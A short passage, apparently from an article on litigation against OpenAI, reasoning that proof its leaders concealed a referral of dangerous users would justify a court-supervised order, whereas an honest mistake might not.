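Proof of concealment would make such an order much easier to justify. If OpenAI made an honest mistake and has since loosened its referral criteria, a judge might think it had already fixed the problem. If its leaders had suppressed a referral to hide the number of dangerous users, she would have little reason to trust them to apply the new criteria without supervision.
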